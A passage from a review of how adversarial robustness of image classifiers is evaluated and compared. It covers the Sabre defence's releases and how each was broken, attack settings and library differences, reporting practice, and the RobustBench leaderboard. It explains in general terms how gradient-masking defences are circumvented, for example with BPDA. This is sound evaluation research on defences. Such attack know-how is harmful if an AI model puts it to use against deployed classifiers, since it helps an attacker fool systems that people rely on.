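| Second release | Added a rounding step that the paper had not described | Added BPDA to the rounding step | Defence broken |
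| Third release, late May 2024 | Made changes amounting to a patch of about 300 lines | Disabled one line | Defence broken |

The rounding step in the second release depends on the attacker's budget. The code rounds each colour value to d decimal places, where

d = max( min( −⌊log₁₀(1.25ε)⌋ − 1, 1 ), 0 )

and ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. At ε = 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, d is 0. If colour values run from 0 to 1, every pixel then becomes fully black or fully white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, so rounding removes any change of up to 0.3 from them. A fair comparison would have applied the same rounding to an undefended network, to show how much the rest of Sabre contributed.

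On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, d is 1, so the code rounds to the nearest tenth. Rounding helps much less here. If colour values are evenly spread, about 63% of them lie within 8/255 of a point where the rounded value changes. An attacker can push each of these values past that point, and rounding then turns a change of at most 0.031 into one of 0.1. Diallo and Patras later said that the second version needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10.

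Rounding is also why the second attack needed BPDA. Exact rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and the gradient of a smoothed version can still be a poor guide, so the attacker needs a substitute gradient, which BPDA provides.

Diallo and Patras said that they had left the extra component out of their paper for lack of space and that it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that the paper should have described any component on which the defence's security depends. Carlini's argument is stronger, because the first release had a robust accuracy of 0% once corrected, so any robustness in the second must have depended on the added component.

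After the second break, Carlini asked for the next version six times over six weeks and appealed to the conference's programme chairs before publishing the criticism on 6 May 2024. The third release followed later that month and again included changes that the paper did not describe.

A researcher comparing a new defence with Sabre in 2024 could therefore have run any of three official versions. Someone who ran the first release with its own attack would probably have reproduced the inflated figures and taken them as confirmation. But Carlini could trace the failure to a single line only because the developers had released their code. Kassis and colleagues could likewise find gradient faults in purification code because it had been released. If Carlini had broken a copy of Sabre rebuilt from the paper, the developers could have blamed the copy.

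### Settings borrowed from another paper

Sound code may come with settings that make an attack weaker than its standard version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, the June 2026 paper on a prototype-based defence, tests with AutoAttack's two self-adjusting versions of PGD, called APGD, and with Square Attack. It omits FAB and reduces the number of steps from 100 to 40, citing another paper's official code for both choices. It also attacks only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, so its APGD attacks take at most a tenth as many steps in total as usual.

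The citation shows that someone else chose these settings, but settings that are adequate for one model may be too weak for another. The defence replaces a network's final layer with one that compares each image with a prototype, or typical example, of every class. Because these prototypes depend partly on the defence's first predictions for the batch, a small change to an image can switch a prediction and abruptly move a prototype. These abrupt moves make the defence harder to attack with gradient-based methods than an ordinary network.

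The paper acknowledges this difficulty. An early version of the defence that relied only on batch prototypes looked robust, but attackers could exploit the ordinary classifier inside it. The final evaluation therefore runs APGD on two substitutes, the ordinary classifier and a smoothed version of the defence, and tests the real defence on the resulting images. It runs Square Attack directly on the defence.

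The paper also discloses its shortcuts and the gap of about 0.5 points they cause between its results and the RobustBench leaderboard. It re-runs every baseline with the same settings and concludes that the gap does not affect comparisons between models.

Re-running the baselines does solve part of the problem. All the models face the same images, so an easy sample raises every score, and nobody has to compare a 40-step result with a 100-step one. To see what remains, let R be a model's true robust accuracy on those images and b the amount by which the attack overstates it. Then

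measured gain = (R_new − R_old) + (b_new − b_old)

Identical settings remove the second bracket only if the attack falls equally short on both models. That is doubtful here, because the evaluators can follow the baseline's own gradient but have to attack the new defence through substitutes. The 0.5-point estimate does not resolve this doubt, because it comes from models that already have leaderboard scores, which the modified models lack.

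The reported gains from adding the new final layer range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. The smallest, from 42.7% to 43.1% on CIFAR-100, is a net gain of about ten images out of 2,500. If the two models disagreed on 5% of the images, the paired standard error would be about 0.45 points, so chance could easily explain this gain.

The largest gain, from 58.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10, is about 140 images, which is far too large to be sampling error. A weak attack could still explain it. Several defences that adapt at test time lost tens of percentage points when Croce and colleagues re-evaluated them. Running all of AutoAttack at its default length on one baseline and its modified version, in addition to the attacks on the substitutes, would show whether the gain remains.

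The paper also leaves unclear which attack was run. It lists "APGD-DLR", where DLR is a loss function, but AutoAttack includes both untargeted APGD, which tries to produce any wrong label, and targeted APGD, which aims at several wrong labels in turn. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes AutoAttack's untargeted versions as fast but less effective, and the targeted ones as very effective but computationally demanding.

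### One attack, several implementations

Even a precisely named attack can vary in strength, because software libraries implement it differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six libraries and the original authors' code. It generally used each implementation's default settings, tested on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, and limited each attack to a combined 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image.

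They recorded the smallest successful change that each implementation found for each image, which gives its robust accuracy at every budget. To estimate the best possible attack, they took the smallest change that any implementation had found for each image. Let c be the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ the smallest budget at which this best attack leaves no image correctly classified, and A the area under a curve of robust accuracy from 0 to ε₀. The score, which they call optimality, is

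optimality = ( c·ε₀ − A_attack ) / ( c·ε₀ − A_best )

An attack implementation has an optimality of 100% if it matches the best known change on every image, and 0% if it finds no successful change within ε₀. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and the best attack lowers it linearly to zero as the budget grows. Robust accuracy then averages 45% over the range of budgets. If it were measured with an implementation whose optimality is 26%, it would average about 78%.

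APGD shows how much the implementation can matter. ART and AdvLib are two of the libraries:

| Data and norm | Original code | Library version | Difference in defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% | 26% (ART) | ART uses five random starts, the original one |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 36.2% | 95.9% (AdvLib) | AdvLib uses the DLR loss, the original cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 39.1% | 97% (AdvLib) | AdvLib uses the DLR loss, the original cross-entropy |

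Cinà and colleagues had APGD search for the smallest budget at which it could succeed. Extra random starts normally strengthen an attack, but ART's five starts used up the permitted passes before the search reached small budgets. ART's score of 26% therefore reflects its default settings under a limit of 2,000 passes. With enough passes at one fixed budget, the same code might do as well as the original.

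On ImageNet, the official code did far worse than a re-implementation. One likely reason is the loss. If z_y is the network's output for the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are its largest and third-largest outputs, then

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Multiplying all the outputs by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does change, which is why it failed on the overconfident model that Croce and Hein tested. But the loss may not be the whole explanation, because the original APGD code scored 98% on ImageNet under the ℓ1 norm.

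The comparison also found programming errors. The original code of one attack crashes unless its starting points fool the model on every image, and one library's version of DeepFool can fail on certain labels. An unsuitable default setting is harder to notice than a crash, because the attack still finishes and produces a robust accuracy that is plausible but too high.

A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), advises users to audit an implementation before relying on it. It attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib, whereas the 2024 paper attributes it to the original code, so even specialists can lose track of which version produced a number. For a deterministic model, an evaluator can depend less on any one implementation by running two and counting an image as robust only if it survives both.

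### What a paper has to state

To repeat an evaluation, a reader needs the exact versions of the defence, the attack and any libraries they depend on. For code in a public repository, authors can give the identifier of the commit, which is a saved state of all the files. A link to the repository isn't enough, because it leads to the latest version.

Authors also need to identify the checkpoint, ideally with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the weights change. Naming the training method is not enough. In the experiment by Rice and colleagues, two checkpoints from the same training run differed by eight points in robust accuracy.

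A perturbation budget is ambiguous unless the paper states the scale of the inputs. Many networks expect normalised images, made by subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing by a standard deviation σ. Normalisation also divides any change to the image by σ, so a budget of ε on the original image becomes ε/σ on the normalised one. For CIFAR-10, σ is about 0.25, so an evaluator who forgets the conversion and applies 8/255 after normalisation is testing a budget of about 2/255. If the code scales images to run from −1 to 1, the same mistake reduces the budget to 4/255.

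Before attacking, an evaluator can run the checkpoint on clean images and compare its accuracy with the published figure. For a deterministic model on the full test set, the two should agree almost exactly. A larger difference suggests the wrong checkpoint or the wrong scaling.

The random seed can determine which images enter the sample, where each attack starts and what noise a randomised defence adds. Authors should state which of these it controls. The same seed may give different results with another library version or batch size, so it is safer to publish the list of test images as well.

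Publishing the attacked images helps even more. Anyone can then check, without trusting or repeating the attack, that each change stays within the budget and that the model misclassifies the image. For a deterministic model, this check proves that robust accuracy on the test set is no higher than the paper reports.

Authors should list every departure from the default settings, including changes that strengthen an attack, and give the default, the value they used and the reason. Citing earlier work is a weak reason unless they also test the setting on their own defence. Carlini and colleagues consider default settings insufficient for a new defence, because attack developers have tuned and tested them only on existing defences. Authors who keep every default should therefore report which other settings they tried and whether any lowered the robust accuracy.

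## Comparing robust accuracy across papers

Robust accuracy figures from two papers should not be ranked against each other if the evaluations tested different things, even if each paper reports its evaluation fully and correctly. Most papers on defences still include a table that ranks the new method against earlier ones, often with figures from several sources.

### What has to match

Two robust accuracy figures should come from the same dataset, and preferably the same images, so that authors can use a paired test. This is difficult on ImageNet because models resize and crop the photographs differently before classifying them. Croce and colleagues treat this preprocessing as part of a model's design and apply the same ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 at whatever image size the model uses. They concede that the changes available to the attacker are then not fully comparable between models.

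The norm and the budget must match too. *ADBM* measures 60.8% robust accuracy for the purification defence DiffPure at an ℓ2 budget of 1. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) lists DiffPure at 82.97% for a budget of 0.5. The two versions also use different numbers of denoising steps, but the budget probably explains most of the gap.

Even if two papers use the same budget, their defences might rank in the opposite order at another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at various ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places. Their set mixes models trained for different norms, so it probably reorders more than a leaderboard for one norm would. Under ℓ∞, they found only one pair of models that changed places above the standard budget. This suggests most ℓ∞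 reordering happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more because robust accuracy at a budget of zero is the same as clean accuracy.

The ranking of two defences can reverse depending on what the attacker knows. Against white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the purifier proposed in *ADBM* scores 47.7% and the best adversarially trained model 70.72%. Against attackers who can only query the defence, or who compute their changes on an undefended model, the purifier averages 91.16% and the adversarially trained model 84.78%. These weaker attackers don't know that a purifier is in use. An attacker who guessed this could build a similar purifier and attack that, so the 91.16% may not hold for long in practice.

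Architecture and extra training data also affect robust accuracy. For the same 2023 adversarial-training method, Dou and colleagues report 63.35% and *ADBM* reports 70.72%, both under AutoAttack at 8/255. The first result is for WideResNet-28-10, a common mid-sized network, trained with one million additional images, and the second is for the much larger WideResNet-70-16, trained with about 50 million generated images. For a purification defence, the size of the generative model also matters. In *ADBM*, it adds 104 million parameters to a classifier of 267 million.

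Finally, a defence can gain robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy. When *ADBM* increased DiffPure's noise from 100 diffusion steps to 150, robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02% and clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. If a paper reported only the robust accuracy, the defence with more noise would seem better.

An invented example shows how much can depend on one condition:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
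|---|---|---|
| Test images | All 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | All 10,000 from CIFAR-10 |
| Budget and attacker | 8/255 in ℓ∞, white-box | 8/255 in ℓ∞, white-box |
| Classifier | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-28-10 |
| Clean accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Extra training images | None | One million |
| Attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
| Published robust accuracy | 63% | 61% |
| Robust accuracy with AutoAttack on both | 58% | 61% |
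| The same, with B retrained without extra images | 58% | 56% |

A leads B by two points in the published results, but B leads by three when both are evaluated with AutoAttack. Retraining B without its extra images puts A ahead again. B is still the better model to deploy, since the extra images are needed only for training, but A is preferable as a training method.

### Copied, re-run and since-lowered figures

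Many authors copy a rival's figure from the paper that introduced it. This saves computing and avoids misrepresenting the rival through a careless reimplementation, but it also carries over any differences in test conditions. Lin and colleagues present their main CIFAR-10 comparison as one for WideResNet-28-10, but at least two of the adversarially trained rivals have almost exactly the scores that *ADBM* lists for WideResNet-70-16. This mismatch favours the rivals. Lin and colleagues also compare the new defence's accuracy on 512 images with figures that RobustBench computes on the full test set.

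Re-running the rival defence under the new paper's conditions removes such mismatches, but a badly trained copy will make the rival look worse than it is, and a weak attack will make it look better. Croce and colleagues mention a 2020 benchmark in which a few defences scored higher than in their own papers. If the model and budget were the same, the benchmark's attacks must have been weaker than those in the original papers.

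The remaining option is to use the lowest figure that any later attack has produced. Carlini and colleagues made this a rule in their 2019 guidance. If a defence originally claimed 99% and later work reduced it to 80%, new papers should report 80%. Lin and colleagues list DiffPure at 70.64% under AutoAttack in one table and at 46.84% under PGD with EOT in another. Under the rule, papers should report the lower figure whenever they discuss DiffPure's robustness at that budget. With the higher figure, DiffPure seems to be within half a point of the best adversarially trained model in the same table, which scores 71.07%.

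Following the rule can create a new imbalance. An old defence may have faced five years of attacks by other researchers, while a new one has faced only its developers' own. If the old defence has fallen from 60% to 46% and the new one reports 50%, the four-point lead may only mean that nobody else has attacked the new defence yet. Authors can reduce the imbalance by testing their own defence with the attack that lowered the rival's score. *ADBM* does this with its 200-step attack, which leaves DiffPure at 42.2% and the new purifier at 47.7%.

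### Adversarial training against purification

An attack can be strong against one kind of defence and weak against another, so using the same attack on every defence does not guarantee a fair comparison. AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD against adversarially trained models, but PGD with EOT has usually been stronger than AutoAttack against purification defences, which make random choices. EOT does nothing against a deterministic model, because the gradients it averages are all identical.

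The figures below are all for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For the adversarially trained models, the AutoAttack results come from Croce and colleagues and the PGD results from Lin and colleagues:

| Defence | Classifier | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2021 model | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | 69.97% |
| Adversarial training, 2020 model | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.88% | 68.66% |
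| DiffPure, tested in *ADBM* | WideResNet-70-16 | 62.70% | 42.2% |
| Purifier of Dou and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| Purifier of Lin and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.12% | 64.06% |

Changing from AutoAttack to PGD raises the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained models by about three points and lowers that of the purifiers by 14 to 21 points. The two newest purifiers look clearly better than the adversarially trained models when only AutoAttack is used, but score lower than them when only PGD is used.

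*ADBM* uses AutoAttack on adversarially trained models and PGD with EOT on purifiers. It justifies this by testing both attacks on DiffPure, and suggests that randomness may disrupt how AutoAttack adjusts its step size. Kassis and colleagues later brought AutoAttack's results close to PGD's by averaging 128 gradients instead of 20, so noisy gradients may explain much of the difference between the two attacks.

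Dou and colleagues (2026) also say that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, and they use PGD with EOT to compare purifiers with each other. To compare their purifier with adversarial training, however, they return to AutoAttack, which they say ensures "objectivity and comparability". Their own results show what this choice does:

| Dataset | Best adversarially trained rival, AutoAttack | Their purifier, AutoAttack | Their purifier, PGD with EOT |
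|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.35% | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.65% | 40.13% | 29.91% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.85% | 66.12% | 55.90% |

The purifier leads on all three datasets under AutoAttack, but trails on all three when each defence is judged by the attack known to be stronger against it. On CIFAR-10 it trails by 1.2 points, which is well within the sampling error for 512 images, so the two defences are about level there. On the other two datasets it trails by almost six points, or nearly three standard errors. The adversarially trained models used extra training images and the purifier did not, so the comparison is better evidence about the finished models than about the methods.

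Lin and colleagues report results for both attacks and argue that a defence should be judged by its worst result. By that standard, they say, their purifier still beats all the adversarially trained and purification methods they compare. Using the worst result is in principle the best of the three approaches, but they ran AutoAttack on a version of the purifier that adds noise for 70 diffusion steps and PGD on one that adds it for 100. Since DiffPure becomes more robust with more noise, PGD would probably have reduced the 70-step version's accuracy below 64.06%.

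Their claim to beat all the adversarially trained methods also depends on which ones they count. The worst-case comparison includes three such methods but omits another, listed elsewhere in their paper, that scores 70.69% under AutoAttack, apparently with WideResNet-70-16. Their own purifier scores 66.41% under PGD with that network.

### The worst attack for each image

Running both attacks on both defences would settle most of this, provided that the evaluator combines the results image by image. Let v be 1 if image i survives attack a and 0 if it does not. For a set of attacks A, the per-image worst case is

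W = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over a in A of v(a, i)

An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose two attacks run on the same four images:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 3 | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| 4 | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Only one image in four withstands both attacks. An attacker who knows the defence can try both and keep whichever works, so the figure to report is 25%, rather than the average of the two accuracies (62.5%) or the lower one (50%).

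Published accuracies give only a range for W. If shares a and b of the images survive the two attacks, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ W ≤ min(a, b)

The CIFAR-10 purifier of Dou and colleagues scored 75.83% under one attack and 62.13% under another, so the share of images it classifies correctly under both could be anywhere from 38% to 62%. For strong adversarially trained models, adding another attack seems to change the robust accuracy very little. The best model on RobustBench in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% when its developers added a further attack, a difference of two images in 10,000.

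For a randomised defence, keeping the worse of two single runs partly measures luck, as the worst-of-ten rule for purification does. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the more damaging attack for each image and a fresh set to score that attack.

Scionis and colleagues apply the same idea to distances. For each image, they take the smallest successful change that any attack in a large pool has found, which gives the worst case at every budget at once. They also build smaller groups of attacks that come close to this result with a limited number of passes through the network. They tested the largest of these groups on 13 models that they had not used to choose the attacks. It matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞.

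AutoAttack also did well under ℓ∞. It scored at least 98.29% on every ℓ∞ model on the optimality scale of Cinà and colleagues, where 100% means matching the best known change on every image. Its lowest score under ℓ2 was 93.67%. The comparison somewhat favours the new groups, because scores are measured against the best results from the same pool that supplied their attacks.

### DEEPSEC and attacks outside the threat model

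*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2019) was an early attempt to compare defences in one framework, with 16 attacks and 13 defences. In *A Critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (2019), Carlini argued that DEEPSEC's results were misleading. One of his objections was that the attacks targeted undefended models, so none of them took the defence into account.

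Croce and colleagues repeat three of the objections: DEEPSEC averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst, used excessively large perturbations, and tested defences in threat models they had not been trained for.

Averaging accuracy across attacks can hide a complete failure. If 15 attacks each leave 90% of images correctly classified and the sixteenth leaves none, the average is 84%, yet the defence has no robustness. Adding more weak attacks would raise the average.

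The objection about threat models is that an attack can refute a robustness claim only if it stays within the threat model the claim specifies. If developers claim robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, breaking their model with an ℓ2 attack or a larger ℓ∞ attack does not refute the claim. A reader who chose a defence from a table that mixes threat models might reject one that does what its developers promised, in favour of one that performs poorly under every threat model.

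There is still a good reason to test outside the stated threat model, which is that real attackers need not respect it. *ADBM* does so openly. It trains its purifier on ℓ∞ attacks, compares it with models trained the same way, and labels the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks as unseen:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ1 (12) | ℓ2 (1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model under ℓ∞ | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% | 36.06% |
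| Purifier proposed in *ADBM* | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 53.5% |

The adversarially trained model's robust accuracy is 23 percentage points higher than the purifier's against the attacker it was trained to resist. If the attacker can choose among the three norms, the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy is at most 8.48% and the purifier's is at most 47.7%. Each ranking is valid for its own threat model. The average over the three norms corresponds to an attacker who picks a norm at random, which few real attackers would do.

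If a defence is claimed to work under several norms, the natural comparison is with a model trained on several kinds of attack. Lin and colleagues list one with a robust accuracy of 25.7% under ℓ∞ and 30.5% under ℓ2, compared with 70.0% and 70.9% for DiffPure. But those figures come from AutoAttack, so they probably overstate DiffPure's lead.

### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench to avoid these problems. Each leaderboard covers one dataset, one norm and one budget, and most of the listed models were trained for that threat model. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on a copy of each model. They mark models trained on extra data, because such data clearly improves clean and robust accuracy.

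To enter a model, developers must have published a paper about the method and must share the trained model with the maintainers, though not necessarily with the public. If developers have run AutoAttack but haven't shared the model, it may appear temporarily, but the maintainers label the result unverified and may remove it.

The rules require a model to have gradients that are generally not zero, to give the same answer every time, and to run no optimisation loop when it predicts. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust, and that no standard evaluation works reliably on all of them. They acknowledge that the rules could discourage research on such defences and say they will relax the rules if a reliable test appears.

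Purification defences that add random noise are therefore ineligible for the RobustBench leaderboard. Lin and colleagues write that their purifier achieves "state-of-the-art performance in RobustBench", but this is a comparison with listed models rather than a leaderboard entry.

The CIFAR leaderboards use all 10,000 test images. Attacking ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take too long, so the maintainers drew 5,000 at random, fixed the selection and published it. One test took up to 15 hours on a single graphics processor. Robust accuracy was highly repeatable, with a standard deviation of less than 0.02 points across four random seeds. Changing the versions of the software libraries changed clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, so the maintainers fixed the versions too.

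Croce and Hein's tests lowered many published figures, and some published CIFAR-10 models had no robust accuracy under ℓ∞. Even AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. Its reported accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reached 7.40% simply by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

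On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign that the gradient attacks had worked badly. AutoAttack now gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. RobustBench has a separate column for the lowest accuracy any attack has produced, and invites outsiders to submit better attacks.

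Bunzel counted the leaderboard's models again in July 2026:

| Leaderboard | Models in 2021 | Models in July 2026 | Robust accuracy of the top model, 2026 | Its clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 63 | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14 | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 6 | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

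The newest of these models dates from 2024. A paper that claims in late 2026 to beat the best model on RobustBench may therefore be using two-year-old work as its baseline. Authors also need to search for newer results, which will not have gone through the same independent test.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists each model's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model would achieve, so readers cannot see how much accuracy the defence gave up. Bunzel's VanillaBench adds this comparison for all 186 models in the table above. It compares each one with the best ordinary model and with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture:

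| Leaderboard | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to a same or similar architecture | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.01 points | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.71 points | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.47 points | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.88 points | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model reflects differences in network design and training data as well as the accuracy lost by making a model robust. Gaps between models with matching architectures are better estimates of that loss, but 94 of the 184 matches use a substitute network because Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact one.

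Comparing a robust model with a poorly matched ordinary model can completely hide the loss of clean accuracy. VanillaBench gives the most robust ℓ2 model a clean accuracy 0.17 points above its ordinary counterpart, but the robust model is a WideResNet-70-16 and the counterpart is a smaller WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%. *ADBM* lists an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 at 97.02%, about 1.5 points above the robust model.

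The same check works for purifiers, which don't change the classifier's weights but still lower its accuracy. In *ADBM*, adding DiffPure to that ordinary WideResNet-70-16 lowers its clean accuracy from 97.02% to 92.5%. The best adversarially trained model with the same network reaches 93.25%, so DiffPure has no advantage on clean images either.

### One shared attack or one for each defence

The strongest evidence against relying on a fixed attack comes from Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which had been published at leading machine-learning conferences and whose developers had all tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated. They chose defences that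 were instructive, so the result does not mean that every published defence fails.

The study also weakens the case for relying on adaptive attacks alone. All thirteen developers had followed the usual advice and still overestimated their defences' robustness. They had good reasons to want their defences to succeed, and a developer who runs out of attack ideas can easily mistake that for robustness. A fixed attack run by someone else does not depend on the developer's skill or motives, and it would often catch a large error. For example, AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences, from 52.4% to 18.50%.

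Scores from adaptive attacks are also a poor basis for ranking defences. If one team spends a month attacking defence A and another spends an afternoon on defence B, the scores reflect the teams' efforts as well as the defences. Both scores are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but B's may be much further from the true value. Using the same attack on both defences equalises the effort, but the remaining errors may still differ in size because the attack may suit one defence better than the other.

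An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to test the claims it collected. Croce and colleagues report that outsiders did this too rarely for the site to give a full picture of the field. RobustBench's column for the lowest known accuracy also depends on outsiders, but AutoAttack gives every model at least one serious test. If nobody submits a stronger attack, the reason may be that AutoAttack is hard to beat or that nobody has tried.

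The shared attack is good enough to rank ordinary adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies differ by more than a percentage point or two. Scionis and colleagues' results support this for ℓ∞, where even a large pool of other attacks found little that AutoAttack had missed. Additional attacks are needed when the lead is small or a model triggers AutoAttack's warning.

Reported robust accuracy for defences that RobustBench excludes is not very informative until they have been tested with an attack designed for them. A shared test for purification would still help. It could specify the images, the number of gradients to average and the rule for counting a success. The computation required need not prevent this, at least for purifiers with only a few denoising steps. The harder problem is that each new purifier may need a different gradient, and an error in computing it could again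 make a weak defence appear to be the best.
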